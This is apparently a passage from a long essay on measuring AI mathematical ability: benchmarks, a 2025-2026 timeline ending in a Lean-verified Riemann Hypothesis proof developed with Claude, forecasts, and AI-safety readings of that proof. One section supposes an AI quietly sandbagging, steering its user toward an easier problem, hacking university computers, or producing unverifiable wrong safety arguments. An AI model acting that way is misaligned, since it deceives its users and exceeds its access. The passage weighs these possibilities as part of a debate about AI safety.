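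Each of these numbers has a definite value, so the series gives an endless supply of well-defined problems. But it would make a poor test, because the difficulty rises far too steeply. Allen Brady published a proof of the fourth value in 1983, and an online collaboration proved the fifth in 2024. The sixth is larger than a tower of fifteen tens, in which each ten is the exponent of the one below. By $n = 748$ at the latest, the value cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, if those axioms are consistent.

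Results about the length of proofs are more useful, because they concern statements that do have proofs. No computable formula can take the length of a theorem's statement and give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a program could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every possible proof up to the limit, but Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can decide this. Even the shortest proofs of some theorems are therefore extraordinarily long, and there is no maximum length.

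Gödel's speed-up theorem, announced in 1936, shows that the length of a proof also depends on the axioms. In a suitably stronger system, some theorems that were already provable have far shorter proofs, and no computable function limits the saving. In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos gave an inference that can be proved in a page or two by reasoning about sets of objects as well as the objects themselves. Without sets, the proof would need more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. The inference would therefore be impossible for a system that lacked the concept of a set but fairly easy for one that had it.

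In March 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of length $n$. The search is finite, but if each position can hold any of ten symbols, there are $10^n$ sequences to try. Gödel wondered whether a better method could make the number of steps grow only in proportion to $n$ or $n^2$. For a proof of 10,000 symbols, $n^2$ is 100 million steps, which a modern laptop can do in about a second. He saw that a machine using such a method could replace mathematicians' reasoning on yes-or-no questions.

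The letter does not settle the question, which is an early form of P versus NP. If a fast method existed, any proof short enough for people to read would be easy to find. Only theorems with gigantic proofs would remain hard, so the difficulty of mathematics on a human scale would have a ceiling after all. Most experts expect no such method exists.

Even then, these results concern only the worst cases. They guarantee that for any given system there are statements it cannot settle, but those statements could be artificial ones that no mathematician would otherwise think about. A superintelligence might find every interesting theorem easy to prove and still be unable to determine whether a particular Turing machine with 700 states halts.

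### Mathematics as an infinite endeavour

Some writers on AI describe mathematics as an infinite endeavour, meaning that whatever people have achieved in it is negligible compared with what remains, and that what remains always contains more novelty than people have met so far. These writers class proving a particular conjecture or building a particular house as a finite endeavour.

Their main reason is that mathematicians keep turning their own activities into new things to study. People who counted sheep came to treat numbers as objects they could add and multiply. Calculations with numbers led to functions, which are rules that turn one number into another, and mathematicians then began to add functions together and study whole spaces of them. Nobody in 1900 could have stated P versus NP, because computation had no exact definition until the 1930s.

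The same writers compare understanding to a growing ball whose outer parts are still confused. The outermost 5% of a ball's radius contains 14% of its volume in three dimensions and 99.4% in 100 dimensions. If knowledge can grow in very many directions, then nearly all of it is always close to the edge. This only illustrates the claim, since nobody knows how to count the directions in which mathematics can grow.

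A critic replies that one fairly simple learning method could discover all this material. The human brain seems to have such a method, and if some mathematics is beyond people, the reason may only be something mundane, such as too little memory. If that is right, new mathematics will never run out, but strong systems may differ only in how fast they learn it, and a test of speed could still rank them.

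The argument also shows less about mathematics than its supporters need. A field could supply new problems forever that were all about equally hard. Those who call mathematics infinite say the same of physics, writing novels, and even cooking mushroom pies. If they are right, mathematics is one of many inexhaustible subjects, and its advantage as a measure of intelligence has to come from the ease of checking answers.

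### Whether difficulty is a single scale

The formula at the start of this section has one number for ability and one for difficulty, so a more able system has a better chance than a less able one on every question. Mathematicians don't fit this pattern well. Litt told Epoch AI that some mathematicians are far better than he is overall but probably couldn't have proved his theorems in the same time, because they think differently.

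Suppose one system has an ability of 6 in algebra and 2 in geometry, and another has the reverse. On algebra questions of difficulty 4, the first system succeeds 88% of the time and the second 12%. On geometry questions of the same difficulty, the figures are reversed, so the mix of questions decides which system ranks higher.

The contest problem in the table shows how difficulty depends on the method. AI models in 2025 solved it by working out the equation of the rotated curve and substituting one equation into the other, which gives

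$$3x^4 + 2\sqrt{3}\,x^3 - 25x^2 - 6\sqrt{3}\,x + 40 = 0$$

A clever student may notice that this particular rotation has the same effect on the curve as a reflection in the line $y = -\sqrt{3}\,x$. The crossing point must lie on that line, so the student only has to solve $x^2 + \sqrt{3}\,x - 4 = 0$. The hard part for the student is noticing the symmetry, while the model has to do a long calculation without a mistake.

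A problem's difficulty also depends on the tools available. Another problem in the same contest is to count the triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can check all 387 million triples, but solving the problem by hand requires a fair amount of number theory.

People's ratings of difficulty may not apply to machines. Every problem in FrontierMath is rated for the background knowledge, careful work and creativity it requires. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher ratings for background and work, but that its scores did not correlate with the creativity rating. GPT-5 and other models of that period showed the same pattern. Litt suggested that a person with limited knowledge often has to invent an intermediate result that a model has already read, so a question that tests a person's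 reasoning can test a model's memory instead.

The age of an open problem is also not a reliable guide to its difficulty. Litt pointed out that perhaps only ten people fully understand the statements of some problems, and none of them may have had time to think about them. He thought that M23 would be solved if the American government devoted a substantial part of its roughly $200 million annual mathematics budget to it. He and Aaron Landesman had solved a 40-year-old problem, but the solution was not very interesting. The Riemann Hypothesis has stayed open for 167 years although many mathematicians have tried to prove it, which is much stronger evidence of difficulty. Litt also noted that important conjectures seldom have very short proofs, which suggests that problems people have worked on seriously are usually hard.

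He rejected human solving time as a measure too. The best students have about an hour and a half for each olympiad problem, but many professional mathematicians would take longer because they would be less motivated and would try many approaches that a contestant knows are unnecessary. This objection also applies to METR's time horizons, which depend on human solving times.

A problem can be hard without being deep. Anyone can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but the product of two much longer primes is extremely hard to factor with known methods. An examiner can make the task as hard as they like by choosing longer primes, yet a correct answer reveals only two numbers. Writing a number as a sum of three cubes is similar. Nobody managed it for 33 until 2019, when Andrew Booker found three 16-digit integers, two of them negative. Such questions can be used to compare search methods and computing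 budgets, but they may reveal little about whether a system can develop a theory.

Unprovable statements can't distinguish more capable systems from less capable ones. The continuum hypothesis, which concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms, assuming they are consistent. Every system that reasons correctly from those axioms therefore scores zero on it. A system could prove it in one line by adopting it as an axiom, but that would show no ability. Proving that the axioms can't settle the hypothesis would have been an excellent test, however, and Paul Cohen's completion of that proof in 1963 was a great achievement.

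### Who sets and grades the questions

Litt said that people who write benchmark questions are usually busy, so they tend to write questions they already know how to answer. Some write questions outside their own field that are hard for them but easy for an expert. One contributor to the hardest tier of FrontierMath instead spent two weeks on a small research project to find a question. This helps make the question harder, but a question whose author knows the answer can't be much harder than what people can do.

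Examiners can set slightly harder questions by using unpublished research. Skuse describes First Proof, a challenge to which eleven mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own work. They had shown nobody the proofs, which were about five pages or less. For harder questions still, examiners have to use ones that nobody can answer. Epoch AI did this in FrontierMath: Open Problems, where a program checks each proposed solution. According to Litt, the need for a program to check solutions excludes whole areas of algebraic geometry and number theory, whose questions rarely ask for something that an ordinary program can check.

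People can pose questions they can't answer, as Erdős did for decades, so examiners would still have questions to set when AI systems passed the best mathematicians. They could give two systems the same thousand open problems and count the verified solutions, without knowing the answers or difficulties beforehand. But if both systems solved everything that people thought worth asking, only other AI systems could set harder questions. A system could test weaker systems well with questions it could answer, but those questions wouldn't test its own limits.

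Proof assistants make grading solutions much easier than setting problems, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem. This was relatively easy for the Riemann Hypothesis, because its statement is short and uses concepts that mathematicians have understood for more than a century. Two independent groups of Lean experts declared full confidence in the proof the day after its release. If a future system proves theorems about objects it has invented, people may need years to understand what the theorems mean, let alone whether they matter.

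Graders also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. By that standard, only people can grade a proof, and the scale can't extend beyond what people can understand. But experts have managed to unpack the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), so people can follow some proofs they couldn't have produced themselves.

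### An open-ended test outside ordinary mathematics

Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC* (2026), propose a test based on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The test doesn't depend on people to choose mathematical problems. The digits of π look random, but a short program can produce as many of them as one likes, so their complexity is low. No program that produces a truly random sequence is much shorter than the sequence itself.

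No program can calculate algorithmic complexity for every sequence, and the team argues that this makes the test open-ended. Examiners can easily generate new sequences and raise their complexity as models improve, so developers can't train a model on the answers.

In the main experiment, models had to find a formula for each of 100 short sequences of zeros and ones. A formula could reproduce the sequence by copying it, by listing the positions of the ones, or by finding a real pattern. If $\rho_1$, $\rho_2$ and $\rho_3$ are the shares of correct answers that found a pattern, listed positions or copied, and $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ measure how well those answers compressed the sequences, the score is

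$$\varphi = \delta_1\rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2\rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3\rho_3}{100}$$

The best language model, ChatGPT-4.5, listed positions every time. Its compression value was 0.419, so it scored 0.042 out of 1. Fifteen of the 28 language models scored 0.000, including ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5. Only the team's own method got a perfect score, which it does by design, and it also supplies the complexity estimates used in grading.

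These results are of little use for comparing the newest models, because questions that every model fails are as uninformative as questions that every model passes. The zeros are also puzzling, because a model that simply copied each sequence would have scored a little under 0.01. Some of the failures may therefore have come from the way models interpreted the task. The models did considerably better on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but the researchers attribute this to memorisation and left those results out of the main score.

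They also report that newer models often did worse on SuperARC while improving on other benchmarks. They take this as evidence that SuperARC measures something more fundamental than the other benchmarks do. But a score that falls while most others rise is a bad sign for anyone who wants a proxy for general capability. The researchers themselves say a system could excel at SuperARC and completely lack common sense or social intelligence.

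The test is also hard to grade. Nobody can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, so examiners can't be sure that an answer is the shortest possible. The team estimates complexity by breaking each sequence into small blocks and looking them up in a table of short programs. The estimates depend on the block size and may miss patterns that extend across blocks. For long sequences, the method mostly measures statistical regularity, which can make the digits of π look complex. It works best on short sequences, where the difficulty is not open-ended. Proofs in ordinary mathematics are easier to grade, because Lean can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody knows whether a shorter one exists.

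## What AI has solved in mathematics, and what forecasters inferred

In October 2021, OpenAI gave the same school word problems to a small group of children aged 9 to 12 and to a language model. The children scored 60% and the model 55%. Five years later, an AI model helped to prove the best-known conjecture in mathematics.

| Date | Test or problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | School word problems | 55%, against 60% for the children |
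| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score, for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| July 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% for the best model |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture | Disproof by an OpenAI model |
| August 2026 | Share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on Riemann's line | At least 67.2%, up from 41.6%, by a version of Claude |
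| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI announces a solution |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| October 2026 | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis and hundreds of other questions | OpenAI releases proofs |
| November 2026 | Riemann Hypothesis | Levent Alpöge releases a proof developed with Claude |

### From word problems to open problems

The 2021 model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, chose among them. By July 2025, models could write olympiad proofs, though neither gold-medal system solved the sixth problem, the hardest that year.

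Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, and its questions resemble research. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later found errors in many of the questions and published a corrected set of 43 for this tier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last one that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The tier had lasted 14 months, which supports the view that questions with known answers can't measure the best systems for long.

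OpenAI's models had already begun to settle questions without known answers. According to Understanding AI, the unit distance conjecture was the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. Suppose someone draws $n$ dots on a sheet of paper and counts the pairs that are exactly one centimetre apart. With four dots, the most they can get is five pairs, by drawing two equilateral triangles that share a side. Let $u(n)$ be the largest possible count. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that for every $\varepsilon > 0$, however small,

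$$u(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon}$$

once $n$ is large enough. The model showed that this fails for some fixed $\varepsilon$, so some arrangements have far more pairs than he expected.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in August, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann Hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When told to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two copies developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The employee mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going".

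Claude showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question lie on Riemann's line, by combining recent work by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000. This does not prove the hypothesis, and even a figure of 100% would not, because a share of 100% allows exceptions when there are infinitely many zeros. For example, the share of whole numbers that are perfect squares approaches 0% as one counts higher, yet there are infinitely many squares. Anthropic said it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof.

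On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem concerning blowup, in which a smooth flow breaks down after a finite time. A day earlier, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) had described new work on simpler fluid equations by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. That work built on results by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Buckmaster were also working on a rival proof for Navier–Stokes, and the announcement started a dispute over credit. De Toffoli and Duede report that Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997.

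OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two do not correspond. When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, it may prove the same conclusion in a different way. Lean's check then shows that the theorem is true, but the written argument may still contain mistakes.

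In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which no outside force pushes the fluid. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Days after the release, nobody outside the team had checked the result, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

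### How large the October release was

On 6 October, OpenAI released so many results at once, in 722 manuscripts, that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Understanding AI counts 706 "significant results", while Quanta Magazine, as cited by Torres, counts 377.

The best figure for how much OpenAI released is 722, the company's own count of manuscripts, but it is a poor measure of how many questions the model settled. Several manuscripts may deal with the same question, which would explain Quanta's lower figure. In that case, 706 is too high a count of separate results, but no published source reconciles it with Quanta's figure. It is safest to cite 722 manuscripts and Quanta's count of 377 results.

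Quanta reports that most of the 377 came from a single prompt, so nobody steered the model. The quality of the results is less certain. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, noted on 12 November that many of them had not yet gone through all the checks he recommends.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof

The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from OpenAI's announcement of 6 October, which included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, to 16 November. He had been working with Claude for some months by then. The proof's central idea comes from a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. Mathematicians proved the equivalent of the Riemann Hypothesis in that setting in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov later found an easier proof.

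Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations have few solutions. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over, in the way that $(x-1)^3$ is zero three times at $x = 1$. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros if one counts each repetition. If there are $N$ solutions and each counts $m$ times, then

$$mN \le d, \quad \text{so} \quad N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

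A polynomial of degree 1,000 with zeros repeated 50 times therefore allows at most 20 solutions. More repetitions give a tighter limit.

To find repeated zeros, one differentiates the polynomial, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge looked for a substitute for the repetitions. He had two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he steered the project toward a setting where they might combine. According to the extracts from his note that Zvi reproduces, Claude suggested using a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain replaces one repetition. For a weighted count of the primes up to $X$, the chain has about $\sqrt{X}$ links, or 1,000 when $X$ is a million. Alpöge thinks this suggestion will astonish mathematicians more than any other Claude made.

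Alpöge says Claude made tens of such suggestions. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he also admits in a footnote that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, has hundreds of contributors. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement.

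Torres compares the checks with four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier for any Lean proof produced by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel, the small part of Lean that does the checking?

The first question was the easiest to answer, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it states that for every complex number $s$ other than 1,

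$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The definition leaves out 1 because the zeta function has no true value there. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, so he had not made the problem easier by rewording it.

Dozens of people recompiled the code without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Anyone can declare a statement to be an axiom in Lean, so a dishonest author could "prove" the hypothesis by assuming it. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for such hidden assumptions. He found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

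A bug in the kernel would be harder to notice. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. All the versions that people tried accepted the proof. Formal proofs show that two of the checkers can never accept an incorrect argument. According to the statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checks also used an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

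The joint statement covers the classical Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... Similar conjectures for many other L-functions remain open.

These checks leave little doubt that the theorem is true, but they don't verify the account of how Alpöge and Claude found it. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which listed its shares that same week, and most of what the public knows about Claude's contribution comes from his four-page note.

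### What nobody understands yet

Several reports took the proof's length as a sign of how far it is beyond human understanding. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said on 23 November that his remark about a 250,000-page version in ordinary language had been a joke, and he apologised for the reactions it had caused. He also admitted that much of the code was unnecessary.

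Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, again with Claude's help. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shortest version on 26 November and found no errors. The original's 17 million lines are poor evidence that Claude can sustain an enormous chain of correct reasoning, since more than 99.5% of them were not needed.

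The argument is still very hard to follow. On a first look, Tao thought it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large set of conjectured links between number theory and other parts of mathematics. Rubinstein has also written an account of the ideas for mathematicians, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and incomplete, because several intermediate results still lack proofs that people can readily understand.

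Some mathematicians think this leaves the main work undone. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it, in a remark repeated in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Tao compared the achievement to strip-mining, which takes all the fruit and leaves a barren landscape, and said that people had learned almost nothing mathematically from it, according to The New Indian Express. That judgement may not last if Rubinstein or others explain the theta lifts. Their work would also help settle whether Claude invented a new concept or combined old ones in an unexpected way.

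A proof by a human author appeared the same day. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a different approach and had written a 940-page draft. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted it about a year earlier than planned. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo says the draft isn't ready.

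### How much a human steered

In a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge trained in number theory, and he chose the approach. Someone without that background might never have led Claude to the right setting.

The amount of steering varied widely among the earlier results. Most of OpenAI's October results needed one prompt and no further help. The August result on the zeros needed an employee to type encouragement for a day or two. The Riemann proof, the most famous of the three, required months of direction from an expert. It is therefore the best evidence of what a mathematician can do with an AI system, though the October release is better evidence of what a system can do alone.

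Expert direction also makes it harder to infer how Claude would perform in other fields. If Claude needs a specialist to point it toward the right problem, its success in medicine or law will depend on whether a specialist there can do the same, and on how quickly they can tell that a suggestion is good. Alpöge could check each of Claude's suggestions against known mathematics and, eventually, with Lean.

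### The Clay Mathematics Institute's position

In early December, the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge its million-dollar prize. International Business Times reports that its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so even a paper published in December 2026 could not earn the prize before December 2028.

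The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement of a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous historic significance", but says that reaching the required human understanding will be arduous. The institute accepts that its rules were written when formal verification was much less developed, yet it defends the principles behind them, which are correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding. So far the proof has met only the requirement of correctness.

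### What forecasters had expected

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano each estimated the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. They chose the question because they disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance.

The gold-medal scores of July 2025 favoured Yudkowsky, but only modestly, because he had given AI about twice the chance of winning gold that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted both men equally should then have given Yudkowsky's view of AI progress a two-in-three chance of being right. Christiano had also given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest olympiad problem by then, and neither gold-medal system solved it. Both men had thought gold unlikely, so the result also showed that forecasters on each side of the debate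 could underestimate progress in mathematics.

Forecasts made in 2026 missed by much more:

| Forecaster | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests | Will anyone solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026? | 10% |
| Terence Tao, in October | When will the Riemann Hypothesis fall? | "Maybe 2050" |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, a week before the proof | When will the Riemann Hypothesis fall? | 2035 |
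| Claude | Will the Riemann Hypothesis fall within 40 days? | 0.05% |

Tao thought a proof would need something beyond current AI. The Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July. Zvi cautions that many Metaculus users don't update their numbers often, so their true expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026. Some people did better. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026.

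The markets then reversed, and the price of a bet that someone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Zvi thinks the price should have started above 5% but calls the jump an overreaction. Mathematicians already had partial results on the Riemann Hypothesis, including OpenAI's in October, and solving one problem doesn't make a very different one ten times easier.

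Experts and markets were clearly too pessimistic about how soon AI would succeed in mathematics. They may also be too pessimistic about AI in other fields, but their errors in mathematics don't establish that. For example, a forecaster who underestimated how well training against a verifier works would have been wrong about the Riemann Hypothesis but could still be right about AI in nursing.

### A warning sign named in advance

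Yudkowsky sees the proof as an early warning. He wrote that the Riemann Hypothesis was the one result people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

Naming the problem in advance matters because it rules out a common mistake. Suppose there are 50 famous problems, and AI has an independent 3% chance of solving each of them in a given year. The chance that it solves at least one is

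$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 0.78$$

or 78%. Someone who waits to see which problem falls and then calls it remarkable will nearly always have something to report. A problem that people chose beforehand has only its own 3% chance. Yudkowsky's supporters can therefore reply to anyone who suspects that AI companies pick off whichever famous problems turn out to be easy.

But naming a sign in advance doesn't show that it is a sign of the right thing. The Riemann Hypothesis has its reputation in AI safety partly because the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2014, described an AI that converts the solar system into computing material in order to settle it. His example illustrated how a powerful AI might pursue a harmless-sounding goal in a terrible way. He did not argue that any AI able to prove the hypothesis would have such power.

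Yudkowsky thinks the proof is the right sign because he expects the methods to extend to other testable tasks, including "make AI better at making AI". He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level can't be used in an ordinary bomb, but most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done, and the same machines can do the rest. The comparison assumes that the same methods work for both mathematics and AI research. Developers can partly verify AI research by measuring whether a change makes a model faster or more accurate. But the research also requires expensive experiments, and nobody can use Lean to check whether an idea is worth the cost of trying.

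Alexandr Wang went further and inferred that models will soon automate all AI research, according to OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까* (2026).

### Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians

In October, Gowers (2026), who won the Fields Medal in 1998, wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that until recently he had worried more about climate change than about AI. He had just agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes were high and he did not know how worried he ought to be.

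After the Riemann proof, he gave a more pessimistic reading. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) cites him as one of those who took the news as a bad sign for AI safety. Snider describes their reasoning in three steps: models that can make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, progress will then speed up abruptly, and current methods of making AI act as people intend will probably fail under those conditions. The last two steps depend on the first, which infers a different ability from success in mathematics.

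Many of Gowers's colleagues had already taken a similar view. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the danger from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see how fast AI is developing without relying on the companies' claims. Their testimony therefore carries weight on the speed of progress in mathematics, but they have no comparable first-hand knowledge of whether the same models will soon design better models or run a company.

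### The argument that the proof is good news

Snider accepts that models will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but he disputes the pessimistic conclusion. In his view, AI luckily became superhuman at research before it could act independently across the real world, so people could now use such models to study how to make AI safe while the models still have no broad desire to act in the world. The usual objection is that any AI clever enough to help would be too dangerous to trust. Snider thinks the Riemann proof is evidence against this, because Claude worked for weeks on a problem beyond human ability and apparently did what Alpöge wanted.

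He points out that Claude could have given up, or persuaded Alpöge to choose an easier problem, and that Alpöge might not have noticed. It could also have tried to break into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. No reports suggest that it did any of this.

The absence of such reports is weak evidence, since few people outside Anthropic have seen the records of the work. Claude also had little to gain from cheating, because Lean would have rejected a false proof. In safety research, a model could write a convincing but wrong argument that nobody can check, and Claude's behaviour on the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't show what it would do in that situation.

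A reader of Snider's post argues that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is excellent news if making a superintelligence safe is about as hard. If safety is much harder, or impossible, the same model may greatly help people build more capable AI without helping them make it safe. Another reader asks how research differs from real-world autonomy, a fair question when a model runs programs and coordinates copies of itself for days.

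### Doubts about whether the skill generalizes

Understanding AI treats the alarming reading as only one possibility, since the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* proposes a rough order in which AI might master fields, from deductive to inductive. A deductive field draws conclusions from definitions, while an inductive one has to learn from observations. Pure mathematics comes first, followed by theoretical computer science, which deals with abstract machines and where AI systems produced a series of major results in the weeks around the Riemann proof. Physics comes later, because physicists need experiments to choose between equally consistent theories. On this view, the proof is strong evidence about what AI can do in the most deductive fields, and weaker evidence the more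 inductive a field is.

The comparison with Deep Blue also supports the doubters. Its victory revealed very little about a computer's other abilities, although many people had thought that chess required general intelligence. The comparison is limited because Deep Blue was a specialised machine, while Claude also writes programs and answers questions about law.

### How much the proof should change a forecast

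Bayes' rule gives the correct size for a change of mind. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that general AI is near, and let $E$ be the news of the proof. Then

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds one gave $G$ before the proof. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the proof is if general AI is near than if it isn't.

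Someone who starts with a 20% probability that general AI is near has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the proof is three times as likely when general AI is near as when it isn't, the odds rise to 0.75, or a probability of 43%. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, they rise to 0.3, or 23%. Two people who start with the same probability and see the same news can therefore end up 20 percentage points apart.

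It is tempting to think that such a surprising event must have a high ratio. But both people could have shared the superforecasters' 10% for the event:

| | Chance of the proof if general AI is near | Chance if it isn't | Belief in $G$ after a proof | Belief in $G$ without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 3 | 21.4% | 7.1% | 43% | 17.5% |
| Ratio of 1.2 | 11.5% | 9.6% | 23% | 19.7% |

In each row, the two chances average 10%, with general AI weighted at 20%. The proof surprised both people equally, but only the first had reason to connect it strongly with general AI. The last column shows that a person who would raise their estimate a lot after a proof should also lower it a little for each year without one.

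The table also shows why some people hardly changed their minds. Zvi reacted only slightly to the news because earlier results in mathematics had already changed his mind. The unit distance conjecture, Navier–Stokes, the October release and the Riemann proof are not four independent pieces of evidence. Once people knew that AI could settle hundreds of open problems, it became more likely that AI would settle a famous one, whether or not general AI was near. If the four were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, a 20% belief that general AI is near would rise to 95%. If the earlier results together have a ratio of 3 and the Riemann proof has a further ratio of only 1.2, the belief rises to 47%.

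The dispute over the ratio is mostly about its denominator, the chance of such a proof if general AI is still far away. Some people think that chance is high because training against a verifier, with an expert directing the work, could produce such a proof without producing a model that can do much else. Those who disagree reply that a narrow system would have stalled on a problem this deep, and that Claude's suggestions came from a model trained on nearly everything people have written.

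Measurements could narrow the disagreement. Anthropic used an internal version of Claude and has not said how much mathematical training it received. If that model improved about as much at tasks with no verifier as it did at mathematics, a ratio near 3 would be reasonable. If its other scores barely improved, 1.2 would be closer to the truth.

The ratio also depends on what "general AI" means. Yudkowsky and Snider are mainly concerned with AI research, which has partial verifiers and relies heavily on mathematics and programming. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could reasonably triple the odds that AI will soon speed up AI research, but hardly change the odds that it will soon be good at running a school.

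## The case that a superintelligence would solve most other problems early

Many people who expect AI to cure cancer soon after it surpasses human mathematicians believe that mathematical skill transfers to other fields. They also think that problems in those fields are easier than the deepest problems in mathematics, so an AI system that keeps improving will solve all of them first. The idea is much older than language models, but its supporters have mostly defended one part of it at a time.

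### The argument in four premises

Put together, the parts form an argument with four premises:

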